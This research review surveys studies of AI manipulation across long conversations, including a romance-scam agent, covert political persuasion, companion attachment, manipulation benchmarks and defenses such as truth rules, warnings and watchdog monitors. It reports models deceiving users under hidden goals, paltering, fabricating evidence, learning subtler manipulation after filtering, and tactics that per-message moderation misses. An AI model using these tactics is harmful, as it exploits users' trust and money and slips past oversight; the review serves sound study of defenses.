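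For an AI adviser that people already trust, then, weeks of honest service may add less influence than Sobel's model implies. They may not add more for a stranger believed to be human, either. In the fourth experiment, people followed human advisers 65 percent of the time and language models 83 percent, which left the humans more room to gain, but a good record helped the language models more. These were also short conversations about reasoning puzzles, with no friendship to build and little at stake.

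### Eight weeks of covert argument

The field experiment was much longer and larger. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

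Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error would be about 0.09 standard deviations before any adjustment for people's earlier views. The covert effect could therefore be zero, but it could not plausibly be close to that of the open conversation.

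The open conversation came last, so its effect had less time to fade, but that can explain only part of the gap. In the political experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40 percent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect of 0.36 faded that much, it would be 0.14, still four times the covert effect.

The small average could also mean that few people gave the chatbot a chance to argue for the policy. If one user in ten ever brought up the policy, an average effect of 0.034 would imply an effect of 0.34 on those users, about as large as that of the open conversation. If everyone brought it up repeatedly, covert argument hardly worked at all. Either way, the average is a good guide to what would happen if a company slanted its chatbot on one economic policy, but a poor guide for something people ask about every day, such as their health.

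### How both results can be true

The two studies differ in nearly every respect except that contact lasted longer than a day:

| | Scam trial | Field experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22 | 3,160 |
| Length | 7 days | 8 weeks |
| Whom people thought they were talking to | A person | A chatbot |
| Attempt at influence | One direct request on the last day | Covert arguments when the topic arose |
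| Compared with | A trained human partner | An unmodified chatbot |
| Result | 46% against 18% installed an app | Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations |

A week of friendship could make people more willing to do favours without changing their political views. Installing an app for a friend takes a minute and doesn't require a change of opinion. In earlier petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI systems that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures.

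The scam agent could also choose its moment and ask outright, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for its user to raise the subject. Kalla's open conversation is closer to the scam agent's request, because it was an undisguised attempt at influence after weeks of ordinary contact. Some of its effect might have come from trust that people developed in the chatbot over those weeks. But the field experiment, like the scam trial, had no comparison group that received the open attempt on the first day.

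For a rough comparison, one conversation with GPT-4o in the earlier political experiments moved the opinions of people who had no history with it by about 9 points out of 100. That is 0.36 standard deviations if the ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points. Eight weeks of familiarity therefore doesn't seem to have made the open conversation much more persuasive, although comparing different issues and samples is unreliable.

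The field experiment did not test whether repeating an open argument helps, because the people who had an open conversation had only one. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), Italian adults discussed the same topic with the same model once a week for four weeks, and reported after each session how far their opinions had changed. This is closer to repeated open argument, but the models were instructed to point out fallacies and stay on the subject, not to argue for a fixed position. The final dataset contains only the 770 people who completed everything, out of 2,644 who registered, so a trend in it would describe unusually persistent participants.

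### Attachment after a month

Romance scammers spend weeks trying to create attachment, and researchers have measured attachment in trials of AI companions, most of which fixed the length of use. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which emotional dependence varied with the type of conversation and with whether people used text or voice. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared using the companion chatbot Replika for three weeks with doing an activity that did not involve AI. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), one group had emotional conversations with an AI for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while another used AI as usual.

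*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the effect of time. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal.

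In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Their interest in AI companionship did not fade in the same way. After a single session, people who had talked with a warm version rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 1.3 points higher than people who had talked with a cold one, a difference that was not significant. After a month, the difference was 5.8 points.

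Kirk and colleagues found that 44 percent of people chose to say goodbye to the model at the end of the month, although doing so took extra time. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28 percent did so after the single session. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month or the single session, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

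Over the month-long trial, people reported feeling increasingly sad at the end of each week's conversations, but most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. They also felt less understood by the model over time, so the relationship did not deepen in every way. Giving the model notes on earlier chats made little difference to most measures, even though people noticed that it remembered those chats. Attachment therefore seems to depend little on such memory.

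About 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. About one more person developed this pattern for every 23 who talked with a warm version instead of a cold one. Over the month, people assigned to emotional topics went from being 4 points more comfortable sharing personal information than those assigned to politics to being 9 points more comfortable. A manipulator could use both the attachment and the information. But the model never asked anyone for a favour, so the trial did not test whether attached people comply more.

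### Why is AI persuasion hard to find outside the laboratory?

Kalla argues that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Kalla's own survey experiments did find strong effects. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

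Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that such results have not carried over to the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans, who did about 90 percent of that spending, lost heavily and, in key races, did worse than polls had predicted. When one campaign used AI chatbots to text voters, only 1.7 percent replied. Tadepalli adds that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained a real audience.

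The election results are weak evidence because many things affect an election and an AI-generated advertisement is a fixed message. The reply rate is more informative, but CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using AI texts to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them, so a low reply rate partly reflects how people treat any campaign text.

To be persuaded, a person has to receive a message and then accept it, and Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) account for both steps in their estimates in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Tadepalli reports that 10 to 20 percent of the voters who answered the campaign's chatbot stayed engaged for an hour or more. Of 100,000 voters, between 170 and 340 would answer and stay that long. If the chatbot moved them as much as Kalla's open conversation did, between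 36 and 71 would change their answer on a policy. A survey experiment on the same chatbot would report an effect of 21 percentage points, because survey experiments pay people to receive the message.

Simon cites an estimate from the same framework that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Low engagement mainly limits how many voters a campaign can persuade at that price. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* likewise reports that the difficulty of getting large numbers of people to talk to political chatbots substantially limits their impact.

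A company whose chatbot people already use does not have this problem. Kalla tested that route and found a shift equivalent to about one percentage point. If the shift is real, a chatbot with 50 million users would shift the equivalent of 500,000 people, which could decide a close referendum. A company could also slant its chatbot on many subjects at once.

Another reason for caution is that successful manipulation may go unnoticed. Gressel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 250 seven-day romance-baiting conversations, which covered the screening and trust-building stages but stopped before the extraction stage. They ran every message through three moderation tools, which flagged between 1.6 and 18.8 percent of the conversations. The researchers judged every flag to be a mistake and therefore reported a detection rate of zero. For example, one tool classified a joke about someone's awkwardness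 as harassment.

One of the tools, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6 percent of fake tax scams, which contain open threats and demands. A week of friendly messages contained nothing similar for it to detect. The other two tools, from OpenAI and Google, missed the tax scams as well because they were designed to catch abusive language, so they would be expected to miss romance-baiting too. Since a model wrote all the conversations, the test also can't show how often the tools would miss real ones.

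Low reply rates matter less to a fraudster than to a political campaign, which gains one vote from each person it persuades and needs thousands. A scam that sends 100,000 messages and finds one victim who loses $50,000 earns 50 cents per message. Gressel and colleagues report that losses frequently reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Tadepalli's evidence comes only from politics and social media, so it does not cover fraud.

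## How can manipulation spread over many turns be measured?

Gressel and colleagues ran each romance-baiting message through the moderation tools separately. Even an excellent judge can miss manipulation when checking messages one at a time, because a manipulative conversation can consist entirely of messages that are harmless on their own. In a hypothetical sale on a Wednesday, a buyer mentions early on that they start a new job the next day and are afraid of being late.

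| The selling agent's message | Judged alone |
|---|---|
| Asks what the buyer needs the bicycle for | An ordinary question |
| Wishes them luck, and says there is no hurry because nobody else has asked about the bicycle | Friendly |
| Asks how they would get to work without it | A relevant question |
| Says, truthfully, that the bus on that route was late twice last week | Useful information |
| Says that a woman who asked about the bicycle on Monday is coming at six, so the buyer should decide before then | An ordinary sales message |

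The agent says that nobody else has asked, then mentions someone who asked two days earlier, so at least one of those claims is false. The agent also uses the deadline to exploit a worry that it had drawn out and then made worse. A reviewer who sees one message at a time can't notice either problem and would score all five messages zero, so adding up the scores would also miss the manipulation.

A stricter filter would instead flag too many innocent conversations. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent messages, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an innocent conversation of 50 messages is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 40 percent.

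Earlier messages can also show whether a request for help is innocent. *HRGuard* (2026) tests AI agents on 1,000 five-turn conversations about manipulative relationships. The first turn establishes the relationship, and later turns ask for increasingly practical help. Half of the conversations come from would-be manipulators who want, for example, a schedule of messages or a way to hide what they are doing. The other half come from victims who want to understand repeated pressure or protect themselves, and an agent that refused to discuss the subject would turn them all away.

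Researchers who label every turn can also overestimate how much evidence they have. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) analyses 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and four chatbot services. They contain 11,639 pairs of messages and replies, each labelled as manipulative or not. Neighbouring turns tend to resemble each other, so their labels partly repeat the same information. If the correlation between neighbouring labels is $\rho$ and fades steadily with distance, $n$ labels are worth about

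$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 11,639 labels would be worth about 3,900. They also come from only five people, and more turns from the same five would reveal little about anyone else.

### Scoring simulated conversations

In *CogManip*, a judge reads whole conversations. The researchers wrote a few sample scenarios, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to generate most of the rest, and screened the results by hand. The final 1,000 scenarios cover emotional support, unclear rules, social issues, purchases and life plans. GPT-4o played the user in every scenario with each of 13 models, which produced 13,000 conversations of four turns each, counting a message and its reply as one turn.

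The researchers gave every model a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and had it write private reasoning before each message. A version of GPT-4o then read the reasoning and the messages, and scored the model from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, including fabrication, false urgency and creating dependence. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to look for strategies that begin in one turn and take effect in a later one. It also rated the simulated user's resistance from 0, for complete surrender, to 1, for full independence.

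Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150, significantly more than the other nine models. All four are highly capable, but so is GPT-5.4, which scored lower. The most common strategies were excessive empathy or flattery, pretending to share the user's aims, and hiding a preference behind apparent neutrality. No model flatly denied a user's experience or kept making a claim that the user had refuted.

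Models tended to blur definitions and endorse users' mistakes early in the conversation. They used fabrication, false authority and bait most often in the middle, and emotional blackmail and attempts to create dependence mainly towards the end. This resembles escalation, but the researchers did not test whether the same tactics would have worked as well in another order.

The resistance index fell as manipulation scores rose, with a correlation of -0.89 across 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario. This is weak evidence that the manipulation worked, because the same judge gave both scores after reading the same transcript, and signs of heavy manipulation may have biased it toward a lower resistance score. The researchers also scripted some of the yielding by instructing the simulated user to waver 30 to 60 percent of the time when the model targeted the user's weaknesses.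 Even without such instructions, simulated targets can yield to repetition alone, which would probably not persuade a person.

To check the judge, 14 people scored 1,680 of the conversations, with two people scoring each one. Some gave totals as high as 120, while most of the judge's totals were between 20 and 40. After the researchers put everyone's scores on a common scale, the correlation between the judge and the people was 0.46, which means the judge's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the human scores. The researchers call this strong evidence of consistency. It may be enough to compare averages over 1,000 conversations, but not to decide whether a particular conversation is manipulative. The judge was also told not to give zeros lightly and to count even one extra sympathetic sentence if the model had planned it, which probably raised the scores.

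A model's score depends partly on its instructions. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to respect the user's autonomy, its score for creating dependence fell by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03. Telling it to pursue aims such as prolonging the conversation raised the scores by 0.70 and 0.36. Neither instruction made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4.

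In four turns, an agent can make an early claim and use it later, but a dialogue that short can't show whether a tenth request succeeds after the second failed, or whether a week of friendliness makes people more compliant.

### Measuring what people choose

Sabour and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of manipulation on people in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They randomly assigned 233 participants to one of three versions of GPT-4o and to either financial or emotional decisions. Each participant worked through three scenarios, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work.

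Every scenario described a user's needs and offered four options, one designed to suit the user best and three designed to be harmful. One harmful option was a tracker that was cheap to buy but came with a subscription that would eventually exceed the user's budget. Participants rated the options out of 10, talked with the agent for at least ten turns and then rated them again.

The neutral agent had instructions to help the user. The manipulative agent had a secret target among the harmful options. Its instructions promised it 100 points if the user chose the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. A third agent had the same goal and a list of 11 psychological tactics. The table shows how often people's top choice changed:

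| Change in top choice | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Manipulative agent with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, for the worse | 28% | 61% | 60% |
| Financial, for the better | 32% | 5% | 4% |
| Emotional, for the worse | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| Emotional, for the better | 28% | 12% | 13% |

Sabour and colleagues also report odds ratios for rating the secret target above the best option. The odds of an outcome with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. The odds ratio for the manipulative agent relative to the neutral agent was 5.24 in financial decisions and 5.52 in emotional ones. For the manipulative agent with the list of tactics, the ratios were 7.96 and 5.71.

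These figures are odds ratios, so they don't mean that people were five to eight times as likely to prefer the target. For example, people were about 2.2 times as likely to change a financial choice for the worse with the manipulative agent as with the neutral agent, but the odds ratio for that result is 4.0.

The list of tactics made no clear difference overall. Many of the third agent's tactics were also mild. In financial decisions, 30 percent of its replies associated the target with pleasant feelings and 23 percent diverted attention from its drawbacks. Only 4 percent fabricated information and 3 percent created false urgency, so a filter for those two tactics would have passed most of its replies.

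Asking people whether they noticed any manipulation would also miss most of it. After the financial decisions, 29 percent of people who had talked with the agent with the list of tactics mentioned signs of influence, compared with 13 percent for the other manipulative agent. After the emotional decisions, the figures were 10 and 8 percent.

The participants chose unbranded, imaginary products for an imaginary user, with none of their own money at stake. Comparing the manipulative agent with the neutral one also combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. In financial decisions, the neutral agent raised the average rating of the best option from 6.2 to 7.2, while the manipulative agent lowered it from 6.4 to 5.8. No participants received the same advice in a single message, so the experiment does not show what the ten turns added.

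The researchers also had to decide which option was best, and a participant might reasonably have disagreed. The fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues avoided this problem because one fund was better regardless of a person's tastes.

### Separating attempts from effects

In their study for Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues measure *propensity*, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, separately from *efficacy*, which is how much people's beliefs and behaviour change.

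The researchers measured propensity by having another language model, the judge, check replies from Gemini 3 Pro for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. Copies of Gemini that had a hidden goal and instructions to use such tactics used at least one in 30.3 percent of their replies. Copies that had the hidden goal but were told not to deceive anyone still used one in 8.8 percent. Both figures come from conversations about public policy, the only subject on which the researchers had validated the judge.

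Efficacy had four parts: strengthening a belief, switching sides, agreeing to an action in principle, and giving up money. In the policy experiments, both versions of Gemini did better than the information cards on every part except money. The two versions did not differ significantly in efficacy, although one used tactics more than three times as often.

Instructions to manipulate had more effect on other subjects. In the financial experiments, they led more people to strengthen a belief they already held, but did not significantly affect how many switched sides or invested their bonus. In the health experiments, where people chose between food supplements, they led more people to switch. Without these instructions, Gemini strengthened people's beliefs less often than the cards did.

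Conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs or behaviour. Conversations in which Gemini disparaged other groups, or cast doubt on the person's surroundings, were more likely to change beliefs. However, the researchers did not assign the tactics at random. A model may appeal to fear because the person is already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

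Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations with simulated participants, and the model used manipulative tactics more often in these than with real people. Simulated participants can therefore distort measures of what a model attempts as well as how often it succeeds. Results from real people don't transfer easily between countries either. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

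### How rankings can disagree

Suppose two agents each talk with 100 people about an extended warranty for a washing machine. The manufacturer's free guarantee already covers the same repairs. Agent A mentions the guarantee but frightens people with stories of flooded kitchens. Most leave, and the few who stay buy the longest warranty, for $150. Agent B is friendly but never mentions the guarantee, and its customers buy a one-year warranty for $30. A week later, researchers explain the guarantee to all buyers and offer refunds.

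| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies containing a listed tactic | 30% | 2% |
| Average rise in the warranty's rating, out of 100 | 4 points | 15 points |
| People who bought a warranty | 10 | 30 |
| Money spent | $1,500 | $900 |
| Buyers who want a refund | 4 | 27 |

Agent A ranks higher on tactics and money, while Agent B ranks higher on belief change, purchases and regret.

Counting tactics takes few resources, detects failed attempts and puts nobody at risk. But a count of listed tactics can miss an omission like Agent B's, because no single reply contains it. Measures of belief change pick up the omission's effect, but they also pick up the effect of honest persuasion. If Agent B had truthfully explained that the guarantee excluded floods, the warranty's rating might have risen just as much.

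Choices show whether an agent can get people to act, and they are most informative when one option is clearly worse. Using money gives those choices a real cost, but a few large purchases can outweigh many small ones, and ethics limit how much researchers can let people lose. Akbulut and colleagues used bonuses of around £3 or less in the UK, which are weak evidence of how people would treat their savings.

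Later regret comes closest to Tarsney's definition of manipulation, which depends on whether people would endorse their choices under better conditions. Measuring it requires someone to tell people the truth, as the researchers do in the warranty example. Even then, some people will defend a bad purchase to avoid feeling foolish, and others will regret following good advice that turned out badly. A comparison group that received honest advice would show how much regret is normal. Neither Sabour and colleagues nor Akbulut and colleagues measured later regret.

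### Manipulation in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they look for in new models and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI's original framework had a category for persuasion, and the highest level in that category was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of ability, none of which is persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's explanation that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, but finds it unconvincing.

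Manipulation has since reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI defines levels of ability and estimates the likelihood and severity of harm for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may address many of these risks better than testing beforehand.

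That argument has some merit, since monitoring can reveal a campaign that spans many conversations and accounts. OpenAI's earlier test, MakeMePay, covered only single conversations and rewarded models for asking for very little. But a monitoring system still has to recognise manipulation, and one that checks each message separately would not flag the bicycle sale. OpenAI's definition of severe harm may also be poorly suited to manipulation. Its examples are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while a scam operation might take $50,000 from each of 20,000 people in separate conversations over several years.

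Google DeepMind (2025) took a more formal approach in September 2025, when it announced a *critical capability level* for harmful manipulation, meaning a level of ability at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. The company's definition, given in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes the level as exploratory and says Google uses the methods of Akbulut and colleagues to test models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

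Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) keeps this level and adds lower warning levels for some other risks, but not for manipulation. Google classes manipulation as misuse, which it defines as harm by "threat actors" who use a model's abilities. That definition fits a romance scammer better than it fits cases where nobody intends the harm, as when Williams and colleagues rewarded a model for users' approval and it learned to manipulate vulnerable users.

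## What protects people from it?

A protection that stops one mechanism can leave the others in place. In the bicycle sale, a rule against false statements would bar the seller's claim about demand, but the seller could still ask about the buyer's deadline and keep refusing lower offers. A buyer who set a maximum of $350 before the chat could hold to it despite the refusals, but might still pay $350 for a bicycle with a hidden fault.

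### Requiring the agent to be accurate

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a truth rule as part of four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 and discussed it with a language model. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

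When the ordinary version of GPT-4o argued for a theory, belief in it rose by 11.9 points. In the next experiment, the researchers also told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and belief rose by 4.6 points. The share of false statements among its checkable claims fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent. The instruction did not significantly weaken its arguments against the theories.

Part of the reduction came from the 14.8 percent of conversations in which GPT-4o did not argue for the theory, often because the facts led it to argue the other way. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it raised belief by about 7.6 points, or 64 percent of its earlier effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the conversations in which it did not, but by these figures, weaker arguments account for about half of the reduction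 or slightly more.

GPT-4o achieved those 7.6 points mostly with true statements. It chose suggestive facts and left out their context, which is called *paltering*. A shop's agent does the same when it quotes only the favourable reviews of a bicycle. Fact-checking each statement would not catch the paltering in either case.

A rule requiring truthful statements does even less against emotional pressure, because emotional appeals may contain nothing to fact-check. The companion bot's most effective reply to a goodbye, for example, was "I want to say one more thing". Restricting some tactics can also lead a model to use others. When the *CogManip* researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to respect the user's autonomy, it used less emotional blackmail but became vaguer and withheld more information, although they suggest that these changes may reflect caution.

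A fraudster would not tell an agent to be truthful, so it matters whether developers can build that rule in. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory or refused to take part, and belief fell by 14 points. This shows that a developer can build in protection, but a fraudster can still use another developer's model.

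Corrections also reduced belief. After the ordinary GPT-4o had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, from people who had the whole transcript, and participants had not acted on the false belief. A scam victim may not learn the truth until a month later, after losing money.

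### Penalising deception in training

Telling a model to be truthful does not always work. In Abdulhai and colleagues' house-viewing task, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model told to be truthful still scored 0.75 for deception. A much smaller model that they trained with a deception penalty scored 0.11.

The penalty depends on the whole conversation. Let $\phi$ list the true features of the house, with 1 for a feature it has and 0 for one it lacks. Let $b^0$ and $b^n$ be the buyer's beliefs about those features before the conversation and after the seller's $n$ messages. The deception score is

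$$R = \frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert \phi - b^n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b^0 \rVert_1\right)$$

where the double bars add up the gaps between belief and truth. Suppose the house has a garden but no garage, and the buyer starts out 50 percent sure of each, so the gaps add up to 1. After four messages, the buyer is 90 percent sure of the garage and still 50 percent sure of the garden. The gaps now add up to 1.4, and the score is $0.4/4 = 0.1$.

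Twenty people rated 60 dialogues for deception, and their ratings correlated more strongly with this measure (0.79) than with a count of deceptive messages (0.67). The measure can also penalise paltering, because true statements that mislead the buyer widen the gap.

The formula misses some kinds of manipulation, though. If the buyer wrongly assumes that the cellar is dry and the seller never mentions floods, the buyer's belief does not change, so the formula does not penalize the seller. It also does not penalize a seller that wears down a buyer whose beliefs are accurate. The penalty may work less well with people, because the listener in training was another language model with no reason to suspect deception. Training can also make manipulation harder to detect, as it did when Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations and their model turned to subtler manipulation.

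### Warning people beforehand

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a lesson of a few sentences, which taught people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then had at least three exchanges with a model that tried to change their opinion.

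In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. A warning reduced the change in their answers by 1.8 points out of 100. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced the change by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance. A longer version, which also revealed which side the model would take, had about the same effect (3.5 points).

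Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut opinion change by 48 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 37 to 60 percent. They got that figure by averaging percentage reductions. When they averaged the reductions in points instead, the result was 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change without a warning. Warnings helped by either method, but the size of the reduction is less certain than the interval suggests.

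The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI. However, the trial measured opinions after a short conversation, so it does not show that a warned buyer would resist repeated demands for longer.

In a longer lesson, tested in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. AI systems were then less likely to persuade them. The lesson also raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings did not explain the protection.

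Warnings seem to protect people less against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side for eight turns. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot less and found it less objective, but were about as sure that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends. The results don't rule out a small effect.

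A warning may help people resist persuasion only when they want to resist it. They may be less inclined to resist a flatterer who tells them what they would like to believe than a persuader who challenges their views in a political debate.

### Saying that the speaker is an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are talking with an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a notice the week before. A chatbot argued for a policy with 1,500 adults in the UK, who were randomly assigned to one of three conditions:

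| What people saw | Average opinion change, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A notice that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same notice, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

In every group, at least 98 percent of people knew they had talked with a chatbot, so the AI notice gave them no new information. The fuller notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test the parts of this notice separately, so revealing that order may account for much of the notice's effect.

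Labels make little difference to how persuasive single messages are either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages shifted the views of 1,601 Americans by an average of 9.7 points. The shift did not differ significantly between people who thought an AI had written the messages, people who thought a human expert had, and people who saw no label.

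Despite these results, an AI notice could help against a romance scam. Participants in the week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues thought the agent was a person, so they would have learned something important from a notice. But a scammer has no reason to obey a disclosure rule, and disclosing the agent's aims protects people only if the operator describes them honestly.

### A second adviser

A separate program can watch the conversation and warn the person without the agent's cooperation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 150 people who planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. At set points the chatbot tried to steer them, for example by favouring a brand or flattering them.

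People followed 71.7 percent of the manipulative recommendations without the monitor and 53.7 percent when it warned them of each attempt as it occurred. When they also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0 percent, which was not significantly different from either figure. Briefing people on the tactics beforehand did not significantly help. Each of the five groups had about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects.

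The warnings worked even though four in five people never flagged a manipulative reply themselves. A person may therefore resist a recommendation without being able to say what was wrong with it.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested warnings in a larger experiment, in which 488 people sent 7 to 10 messages to an agent with a harmful hidden aim. After the agent's third reply, half of them saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw tags on its manipulative replies and a running count of its tactics. This group's beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the agent's aim than those of people who saw no warnings.

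The tags came from the agent's own private plan, which a real manipulator would not share. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human judges agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model agreed with them barely more than chance would predict. No group in the experiment saw the opening notice without the tags. Since a general warning can protect people by itself, the tags may have added less than the 78 percent suggests.

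### Pauses and limits fixed in advance

A cooling-off period lets people cancel an agreement after the agent has stopped talking to them. It should help most when they agreed because they were tired or found it rude to refuse. Research on human requesters gives some indirect support. The door-in-the-face technique, which follows a refused large request with a smaller one, gets many more people to promise money than to give it, so people seem to back out when they have time to.

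Other kinds of influence last through a pause. In Freedman and Fraser's experiment, a small request still seemed to raise agreement to a large one three days later. In the political experiments, some of the opinion change lasted a month. A buyer who believes a lie about the bicycle will still believe it the next morning unless they use the time to check.

Some state laws require a reminder to take a break every three hours. That reminder would not have appeared during any of the single conversations in the persuasion experiments, most of which lasted under 20 minutes. It could interrupt an evening with a companion app, but when the user says goodbye, the app could plead with them to stay.

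Setting a limit in advance on how many requests to hear helps protect people from repeated pressure. If each request has a 10 percent chance of success, a person who always leaves after refusing twice gives in 19 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for someone who stays for ten requests. The limit helps whether or not pressure wears people down, provided they keep to it.

Ordinary software can enforce an AI buyer's price limit by rejecting any higher price, even if the language model has agreed to it. This check would have blocked the losses that one trained seller caused buyers in *Used Car Salesbots?*. It would not have stopped the seller from taking nearly all the gains below the limit.

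### The European ban

The AI Act bans manipulative techniques in *Article 5*. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The ban applies only where there is significant harm, which can be physical, psychological, financial or economic.

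The harm threshold leaves much everyday manipulation outside the ban. Unlike a romance scam that takes someone's savings, a seller's lie about demand that gets an extra $20 for a bicycle probably does not cause significant harm, although consumer law may still apply to it. DLA Piper lists examples from the European Commission's guidelines, including a chatbot that impersonates a person's friend.

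European law addresses harm that builds up. The AI Act's preamble, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". The Commission's non-binding guidelines add cumulative effects, scale, duration and reversibility to the factors for judging whether harm is significant, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. An agent that takes $20 from someone every week for years would therefore be harder to defend than one that does so once. But influence that accumulates without a clear harm, such as a chatbot's slow pressure on its users' politics, is much harder to fit under the ban.

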